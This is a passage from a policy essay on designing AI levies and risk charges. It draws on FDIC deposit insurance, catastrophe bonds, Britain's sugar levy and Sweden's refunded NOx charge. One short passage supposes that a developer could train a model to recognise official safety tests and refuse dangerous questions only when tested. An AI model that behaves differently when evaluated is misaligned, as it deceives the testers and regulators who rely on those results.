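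There is less evidence that the charges made banks behave more safely. The best evidence comes from a change in the base on which banks were charged. Until 2011 they paid only on domestic deposits, so they could reduce their bills by borrowing in other ways. Congress then extended the base to nearly everything they owed. A study by the Bank for International Settlements, which Garnett and colleagues cite, found that US banks, especially large ones, moved from volatile wholesale funding to more stable domestic deposits. Foreign banks' US branches, which the wider base did not affect, made no such change.

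That comparison makes it more likely that the charge caused the shift, although US banks also faced many other new rules at the time. The comparison doesn't show that graded rates made banks lend more carefully, and the incentive to do so was small. For a healthy bank with $1 billion of deposits in 2007, the difference between the lowest and highest rate was $200,000 a year. An extra 1% on $100 million of riskier loans would have earned a bank $1 million.

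### What an AI version would need

To charge AI companies in the same way, Holm would need a supervisor that could rank them by risk. Bank examiners can inspect a bank's loans and question its managers. An AI supervisor would need similar access to a developer's models, its protection against theft and the way it monitors its agents.

It would also need data on losses. The FDIC based its 2016 formula on hundreds of bank failures. In 2006, few banks had failed recently, so it had to predict downgrades in examiners' ratings instead. Those predictions were part of the method that scored only 0.35 just before the crisis. An AI supervisor could predict minor incidents, such as agents exceeding their permissions, but the companies with the most minor incidents may not be the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

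The FDIC's method for large banks is a closer parallel for AI, because large banks are few and rarely fail. The FDIC had its own experts rank the banks by risk, then chose the financial measures that best predicted the ranking. An AI supervisor could use the same method without waiting for a catastrophe, but its formula would repeat any mistake the experts shared.

Finally, a fund has to be large enough to pay for the failure. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market, a 10% tax on AI use raised $9.5 billion a year. At that rate, saving enough to cover the earlier $10 trillion catastrophe would take more than 1,000 years. The fund could cover a $20 billion cyberattack after a little over two years, so it might be worth having for smaller disasters.

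A fund of that size would also fill up during years without a disaster. If lawmakers then stopped the charge, as Congress did for most banks in 1996, AI companies could expand dangerous activities without paying for the added risk. Holm should therefore insist that companies keep paying for risk after the fund reaches its target.

### Compulsory insurance for AI companies

The government could instead require AI companies to buy liability insurance and let insurers judge the risk. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) prefers this to letting developers choose their own safety auditors. A strict auditor may lose customers to a lenient one, but an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money. Insurers can also inspect a company and refuse to cover it until it fixes a problem.

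This works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer, like a developer, can't lose more than it has. In the earlier example of a 0.1% yearly chance of $10 trillion of damage, an insurer with $50 billion would expect to lose only $50 million a year. Competition between insurers could push the premium down towards that sum, which would leave out 99.5% of the expected damage.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests filling the gap with catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If they put up $100 million and think the disaster has a 1% chance each year, they will want at least $1 million a year for taking the risk. A developer that convinced them it was safer would pay less.

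The bonds bring in more money, but they would still underprice the worst outcomes. Investors who expect that a catastrophe would kill them, or that they would lose everything in the collapse that follows, gain nothing by keeping their money out of the bond. So they have little reason to charge extra for that risk, however likely they think it is.

A proposal in Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't afford. Suppose there are five, each worth $500 billion, and one causes $900 billion of damage. That company would lose everything, and the other four might pay $100 billion each to cover the remaining $400 billion. Joint liability would give the companies a strong reason to watch one another, but their combined $2.5 trillion would cover only a quarter of a $10 trillion loss. The US nuclear industry already has a similar arrangement,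 which Reddy describes in a blog post on insurance. Each operator buys private insurance, and after a major accident all of them pay extra premiums.

The government could also cover losses above what private insurers can afford. If it did this for free, companies would pay for ordinary accidents and taxpayers would pay for catastrophes, which is the opposite of what Holm wants. If it charged for the cover, officials would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe themselves.

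Insurers are pulling back from covering AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would amount to a ban. A government could avoid this by requiring only as much insurance as the market offers, but the largest losses would then remain uninsured.

Even limited insurance might make a catastrophe less likely if the same carelessness causes both small and large accidents. An insurer that has to pay when a company's AI agents delete customers' records will want the company to supervise those agents, which also reduces the chance of losing control of them. The insurer has much less reason to worry about users who seek help with a pathogen, because they may cause no claims until there is an attack.

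## Designs for AI that combine revenue and risk pricing

Compulsory insurance would raise no money for Reyes's fund, because the premiums go to insurers. If she and Holm want a law that meets both their goals, they have five main designs to choose from.

| Design | Base | Who pays | Who measures | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate levies | AI sales, plus something closer to the danger, such as unsupervised agents | Sellers of AI, and companies that run agents | Tax authority for sales, safety agency for agents | Nobody can meter the danger, or lawmakers drop a charge that raises little |
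| One meter with a surcharge by risk class | Sales or tokens, sorted into classes | Sellers, who pass the cost on | Tax authority counts, safety agency sets the classes | Developers gather just below a class boundary |
| Risk charge refunded to the industry | A measured sign of danger, such as failed safety tests | Developers with worse results than average | Safety agency | It raises no money, and gives weak incentives when there are few firms |
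| Revenue levy with separate rules | AI sales | Sellers | Tax authority for the levy, licensing body or courts for the rules | The tax passes and the rules don't |
| Broad levy earmarked for safety | AI sales | Sellers | Tax authority | The money goes elsewhere, or becomes a reason to protect AI use |

In the United States, the safety agency would probably be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests AI models.

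### Two levies with separate meters

Two separate levies, one for revenue and one for risk, follow Tinbergen's rule most closely. Reyes taxes AI sales at 3%, and Holm chooses the tax base most closely tied to the danger. If Holm fears that thieves will copy a model, he can charge the developer for releasing it. If he fears unsupervised agents, he can charge for each agent, including those a developer runs for its own work. A surcharge on sales wouldn't cover those in-house agents because nobody sells their services.

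This freedom requires a second measurement. Reyes can start from invoices, but Holm would have to define an agent and find out how many each company runs. Suppose a program works through 50 tasks one after another. Its owner could call it one agent and owe $5, while an inspector might count 50 agents and ask for $250.

A corrective charge that works also ends up with few defenders. If Holm's levy reduces risky activity until it brings in $20 million a year and costs $30 million to run, someone seeking savings will propose abolishing it, even if the harm it prevents far exceeds that cost. Congress repealed its small tax on hazardous waste after about three years, although that tax had other faults.

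### The British soft drinks levy

Britain's Soft Drinks Industry Levy shows how a surcharge by class works. Soft drinks already carry VAT at 20%, which raises money whatever is in them. Since April 2018, producers and importers have also paid a charge per litre that depends on sugar content. HMRC's *Check if your drink is liable for the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* lists the rates.

| Sugar per 100 ml | Rate per litre, April 2018 to March 2025 | Rate per litre from April 2026 |
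|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 g | 0 | 0 |
| 5 g to less than 8 g | 18p | 20.8p |
| 8 g or more | 24p | 27.8p |

At the original rates, a producer saved 18p a litre by cutting a drink's sugar from 5.1 g to 4.9 g, but nothing by making the much larger cut from 7.9 g to 5.1 g.

The Institute for Government's *Sugar tax* reports that the sugar sold in soft drinks fell by 35.4% between 2015 and 2019, from 135,500 tonnes to 87,600, even though people bought more soft drinks. Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction*, which uses official figures, puts the fall at 39.8% by 2024. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) credits the levy with removing "almost half the sugar" from shop-bought soft drinks. That is true of the average drink, whose sugar content fell by 47.4%, but total sugar fell less because people bought 13.5% more soft drinks.

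These before-and-after figures also include any fall that would have happened without the levy. *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Brogaard and Vyas, 2026) cites an estimate that the levy itself reduced purchases by about 18 calories per person per day. Nearly 80% of the reduction in sugar came from producers changing recipes, and the rest from customers switching drinks.

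Producers changed their recipes sooner than the government expected, which reduced revenue. At the 2016 Budget, the government forecast that the levy would raise £520 million in 2018-19, according to BeverageDaily's *Shortfall in soft drinks levy attributed to ‘aggressive’ reformulation* (2018). It raised £240 million that year, according to a minister's answer copied in Streetguide's *Parliamentary written question* (2020). New recipes explain only part of the difference. FoodBev reported that one £105 million cut to the forecast followed a correction to data that had overstated how many of these drinks people bought in pubs, restaurants and cafés.

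Revenue then held up. In March 2018 the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2018) forecast about £240 million a year, but HMRC's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy statistics commentary 2026* (2026) shows receipts of £355 million in 2022-23 and £327 million in 2024-25. About 98% of what producers owed in 2024-25 was at the higher rate. Reyes would be pleased with the steady revenue, but Holm would notice that it comes from the sugariest drinks, whose makers have not changed them enough.

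### Crowding below the boundary

Before the levy, drinks with between 4.5 g and 5 g of sugar made up 2% of the litres people took home. Afterwards they made up 10%, because many producers had cut the sugar in their drinks just enough to avoid the tax. The government will therefore lower the boundary to 4.5 g in January 2028 and extend the levy to sweetened milk drinks.

Brogaard and Vyas simulated both changes and found that new recipes can make a tax less effective. If no producer changes a recipe, sugar from soft drinks falls by 2.06% in their middle case, because prices rise and customers switch, mostly to diet drinks. If 65% of the affected products change, sugar falls by only 1.14%. The products nearest the boundary need only a small cut to avoid the tax, and their customers then have no reason to switch. If every affected product changes, sugar falls by 1.43%.

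A tax on each gram of sugar would remove the boundary. The National Food Strategy, a 2021 review for the British government, recommended a rate of £3 per kilogram. A drink with 4.9 g per 100 ml, which is untaxed under the levy, would be taxed at about 15p a litre, and its maker would reduce the tax with every further gram it took out.

Drink producers could also easily replace sugar with sweeteners and sell nearly the same drink, and they had two years between the announcement and the first tax bill. An AI developer may have no harmless substitute, because the ability that makes a model dangerous can be the one customers pay for, such as helping a security company break into its clients' computers.

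### A 3% levy with a surcharge on reduced safeguards

An AI levy could use the same structure. Suppose developers sell two versions of their models. The ordinary version refuses dangerous requests. The other has reduced safeguards, answers many of those requests, and is available to approved customers, such as security researchers. Reyes charges 3% on all sales. Holm adds $1 for every million tokens that customers use with reduced safeguards.

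The total market is $100 billion. Customers spend $2 billion of that on the reduced-safeguard version, which buys 400 trillion tokens at $5 per million. Much of that use is routine work, such as writing reports, that the ordinary version does just as well. Suppose the surcharge leads customers to move 70% of their reduced-safeguard use to the ordinary version, and their total use stays the same.

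| | Before customers respond | After they respond |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with reduced safeguards | 400 trillion | 120 trillion |
| Revenue from the 3% levy | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Revenue from the surcharge | $400 million | $120 million |

The use that worries Holm falls sharply, and Reyes keeps her $3 billion because customers still pay the levy on the work they moved. As with the FDIC's charges, the common rate and the gap between classes can change separately. Reyes could raise the levy to 4% in a recession without changing the $1 surcharge.

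The revenue and risk parts of the tax should use different kinds of rate. If the risk surcharge were 20% of the price, a developer could bill a $1 million contract as $990,000 of ordinary access and $10,000 of access with reduced safeguards, whatever the customer used, and owe a surcharge of only $2,000. A fixed surcharge per token prevents this if an auditor can check the developer's records of which version answered each request.

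The surcharge would do little to stop an attacker. Someone who needed 10 million tokens of help with a weapon would pay a surcharge of $10, while a security company that used 200 billion tokens to find and repair flaws would pay $200,000. The company's work may make everyone safer, in which case Holm should subsidise it. An attacker may also bypass the ordinary version's safeguards and pay no surcharge. The surcharge is more useful against risks that grow with the amount of use, such as unnoticed mistakes by agents with reduced safeguards.

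### Who would set the classes

The British Parliament could write its sugar thresholds into law because any laboratory can measure the sugar in a drink. If Congress wrote test questions for AI models into law, developers could train their models to pass them. CAISI could keep its questions secret and change them often, but it would need to test each important update, and its budget is small. Developers could also classify their own models and hire auditors to confirm the results. This would be cheaper, but developers could look for a lenient auditor.

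The most workable arrangement is probably for CAISI to set the risk classes and the tax authority to collect the money. Developers would pay the highest rate on any model that CAISI has not tested, so they would want to cooperate with testing.

Developers could still lower their bills. Suppose a model counts as having reduced safeguards if it answers more than 5% of the dangerous test questions. A developer whose special version answers 30% could train it to recognise the test and refuse more of the questions only then. Or the developer could make a real improvement by reducing the figure to 4.9%, but stop there, as many drinks makers did when they cut sugar to just under 5 g per 100 ml.

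The ordinary versions could also become more permissive. Customers avoiding the surcharge would look for the most permissive model outside the higher class, so a developer whose ordinary version answers 1% of the questions might loosen it to win their business. In the worst case, every model would answer 4.9% of the questions. If dangerous requests were spread evenly across all tokens in the market above, the share answered would rise from about 1.6% to 4.9%. Holm could prevent this by charging for each percentage point, as the National Food Strategy proposed for each gram of sugar, but his tests would then have to be accurate to within a point.

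### Sweden's refunded charge on nitrogen oxides

Holm could avoid classes by charging for a measured harm and returning the money to the industry. Sweden has done this since 1992 with nitrogen oxides, gases from burning fuel that acidify soil. According to an English version of the law from Naturvårdsverket, the country's environmental protection agency, the charge is SEK 50 (roughly $5) per kilogram. The charge covers boilers, engines and gas turbines that produce at least 25 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year.

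A plant with a continuous meter can pay for its measured emissions. If a plant has no meter, the law assumes it emits 250 milligrams for each megajoule of fuel. A plant that burned 100,000 megawatt-hours of fuel would then owe SEK 4.5 million. If a meter showed that it had emitted only 40 tonnes, it would owe SEK 2 million, so a clean plant has a reason to install one.

The agency returns the revenue to the plants in proportion to how much energy they produced that year. Leaving out running costs, each plant's bill is:

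net payment = SEK 50 × (its emissions in kg − its share of energy × total emissions in kg)

Suppose the plants together emit 10,000 tonnes and pay SEK 500 million. A plant that produces 1% of the energy and 2% of the emissions pays SEK 10 million and gets back SEK 5 million. If it produced 0.5% of the emissions, it would pay SEK 2.5 million and get back the same SEK 5 million. The OECD's *The Swedish Tax on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* describes the tax as high. The refund makes a high rate easier to accept, because the industry as a whole gets its money back and the large plants don't lose business to small ones outside the scheme.

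Emissions per unit of energy have more than halved under the charge, according to Naturvårdsverket. Industry's emissions from chemical and other processes, which the charge doesn't cover, have fallen by only about 18% since 1990. That comparison suggests the charge helped, but process emissions may be harder to reduce. The agency also warns that years are difficult to compare directly, because the number of plants varies and the size threshold has changed.

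*Diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (2014) gives more direct evidence. It found that plants were more likely to adopt technologies that clean the gases after combustion when doing so would save them more in net charges. Savings had no such effect on the adoption of other abatement technologies.

According to the International Energy Agency's summary *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge*, the charge was also meant to encourage lower energy output. The refund works against that aim because a plant that produces more energy gets more money back.

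### A refunded charge for AI

Holm might charge AI developers for failures in official safety tests and return the money in proportion to sales. Suppose two developers have equal sales, and testers send each model 1,000 dangerous requests. One model answers 40 and the other 10. At $10 million per answer, the developers pay $400 million and $100 million. Each gets back half the total, or $250 million, so the developer with the weaker safeguards loses $150 million and its rival gains that amount.

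The refund weakens the incentive when there are so few companies. If the first developer fixes ten failures, its charge falls by $100 million, but its refund falls by $50 million. In general:

saving per unit of harm avoided = charge × (1 − the company's share of the refund)

A Swedish plant with 1% of the energy keeps 99% of the incentive, while an AI developer with 40% of sales would keep only 60%. Holm could correct for this by raising that developer's rate by two thirds.

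A more basic problem is that a safety test measures only how a model answers the testers' questions, whereas a meter in a chimney measures the harmful gas itself. A developer could improve its score by adding a filter that blocks bad answers, much as Swedish plants cleaned their exhaust gases. The filter might be worthwhile, but a thief who copied the model could run it without the filter.

The refund also keeps the average price of AI from rising much, so people would use AI almost as much as they would without the charge. If each request became half as dangerous while use quadrupled, the total danger would double. Reyes wouldn't mind the growth in use, since her 3% levy would raise more. But the charge raises no revenue for her, so she would still need the levy.

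### A revenue levy with rules beside it

Holm could leave taxation to Reyes and ask for rules instead. A licence for access to reduced safeguards might require developers to check each customer's identity, record requests and cut off anyone who misused the model. This would stop some attackers whom a $10 surcharge would not deter, and the security company could keep doing useful work without paying $200,000. Liability could cover accidents small enough for a company to pay for.

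Neither lawmaker would have to price catastrophe, and changing a rule would hardly affect the budget. If the licence halved the $2 billion market for access with reduced safeguards and no customers switched to the ordinary version, Reyes would lose $30 million, or 1% of her revenue. The Superfund divided the work between taxes and rules similarly.

But enforcing rules requires inspectors and testers. Faivre and Cen point out that states including California, Colorado and Illinois have passed AI laws that depend on government monitoring and investigation for enforcement but don't fund that work. Revenue from Reyes's levy could easily cover the cost if she agreed to share it.

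Splitting the package also carries a political risk. Companies might support the levy and then argue that they don't need a licence because they have already paid for the dangers they create. Faivre and Cen list a related concern, that firms may treat a tax as a fee to pay instead of a reason to behave differently.

### The best case for one levy

Holm's best reason to support Reyes's bill on its own is that safety work costs very little compared with what a token tax could raise. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 and at least $55 million for AI research across its parent institute. Mark Cuban wants his token tax to raise about $10 billion a year, a thousand times CAISI's maximum. Earmarking 1% of that for CAISI would give it $100 million a year.

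Spending on safety work might reduce the danger far more than the tax itself. In the invented market, the uniform levy that raised 200 for Reyes reduced dangerous use by only 5.5%. If she increased the rate from 0.275 to about 0.324, she would raise another 20 for safety work. The higher rate would add about 15 in efficiency loss and avoid about 5 of damage, so the net cost, including the 20 spent on safety, would be about 30. Dangerous use would still do about 468 of damage, so the safety work would pay for itself if it reduced that by a little over 6%. If it reduced the damage by a fifth, society would be about 64 better off, compared with a gain of 5 from the best uniform corrective levy.

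It is uncertain whether safety work could achieve this, and in a third of Jones's simulations the best amount to spend on it was nothing. But testing models and protecting them from theft can reduce dangers that no tax on ordinary customers would affect.

A single levy is also the easiest design to run. It needs one tax return and one set of auditors, and has no risk classes for developers to manipulate. Faivre and Cen argue that an AI tax could start quickly because governments already know how to collect taxes and firms know how to pay them. Even small firms could often comply without hiring a new team, which is less likely under rules written specially for AI.

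Such a tax may also be popular. Ramzanali cites a 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another poll, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to support workers. Political groups published both polls, so the wording may have increased support. The second poll also asked about spending the money on workers, as Reyes proposes, and voters may be less enthusiastic about paying for a government testing laboratory.

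Several plans from 2026 combine some of these aims. Faivre and Cen want AI taxes to provide steady funding for oversight, and Casar welcomes some slowing of AI as a side effect of his token tax. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would use money from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. A lawmaker could add safety work to the uses of a fund like Kelly's.

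CAISI could do the same work with $100 million from any other tax, which weakens this case. A levy on AI is therefore worth having for safety only if Congress is more willing to approve the money when AI companies pay it.

### What the Byrd rule would allow

Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of its 100 members to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, which Faivre and Cen see as a significant advantage of taxing AI over regulating it. The British chancellor took a similar shortcut with the soft drinks levy. According to the Institute for Government, the head of the prime minister's policy unit said the chancellor feared other ministers would block the levy, so he put it in a finance bill, which didn't need their collective agreement.

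In the United States, the Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can include. A senator can object to any part of the bill that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other purposes. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

A 3% levy on AI sales should pass this test easily, and so should direct funding for CAISI, because it changes government spending. A licence requirement or a new liability rule probably would not. In 2017, for example, Congress used reconciliation to cut the tax penalty for lacking health insurance to zero, but left the requirement to have insurance in the law. A bill that combined Reyes's levy with Holm's rules could therefore lose the rules in the Senate.

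The surcharge is harder to judge under the Byrd rule. At $1 per million tokens it would raise $120 million in the earlier example, which is a real effect on the budget. If Holm raised it until nobody bought access with reduced safeguards, the official revenue estimate would be close to zero, and opponents could object that it was a ban disguised as a tax. The surcharge is therefore more likely to survive if it is low enough that some of the dangerous use continues. Testing a model to decide its tax class might survive as part of collecting the tax, but a rule against releasing untested models probably wouldn't.

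Congress can pass corrective charges through reconciliation. In 2022 it used the process to create a charge on methane leaks from large oil and gas facilities, starting at $900 a ton. But a later majority can use the same process to undo such charges, and in 2025 Congress postponed the methane charge until 2034. Holm's charge would need to win enough supporters to survive the next election.

### When the money goes elsewhere

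The soft drinks levy also shows how easily a government can redirect earmarked revenue. In the UK government's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy comes into effect* (2018), ministers promised the revenue to school sport and a fund for pupils' health. The Institute for Government reports that after the first year, the government gradually absorbed the revenue into the general budget.

Congress could make diversion harder by creating a trust fund in law. Even then, if the levy gave CAISI $10 million a year, Congress could cut the $10 million that CAISI gets from the ordinary budget, leaving it no better off. An earmark of $100 million would be much harder to offset this way.

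Earmarking can also make the recipients dependent on AI sales. If CAISI received 1% of the revenue from a 3% levy on a $100 billion market, its share would be $30 million. If it then persuaded the government to withdraw dangerous products with $10 billion of sales, it would lose $3 million, a tenth of that income. Holm could prevent this by giving CAISI a fixed sum each year.

Reyes's fund would be harder to protect. Withdrawing the same products would cost it $300 million, enough to pay for 5,000 public jobs at the $60,000 each assumed earlier. AI companies could name the towns that would lose those jobs, and the towns' lawmakers would have a reason to leave the products on the market. To avoid this, the law could guarantee that general tax revenue would replace any money the fund lost to a safety decision. The $300 million is less than 0.02% of what the federal government collects in payroll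 taxes each year.
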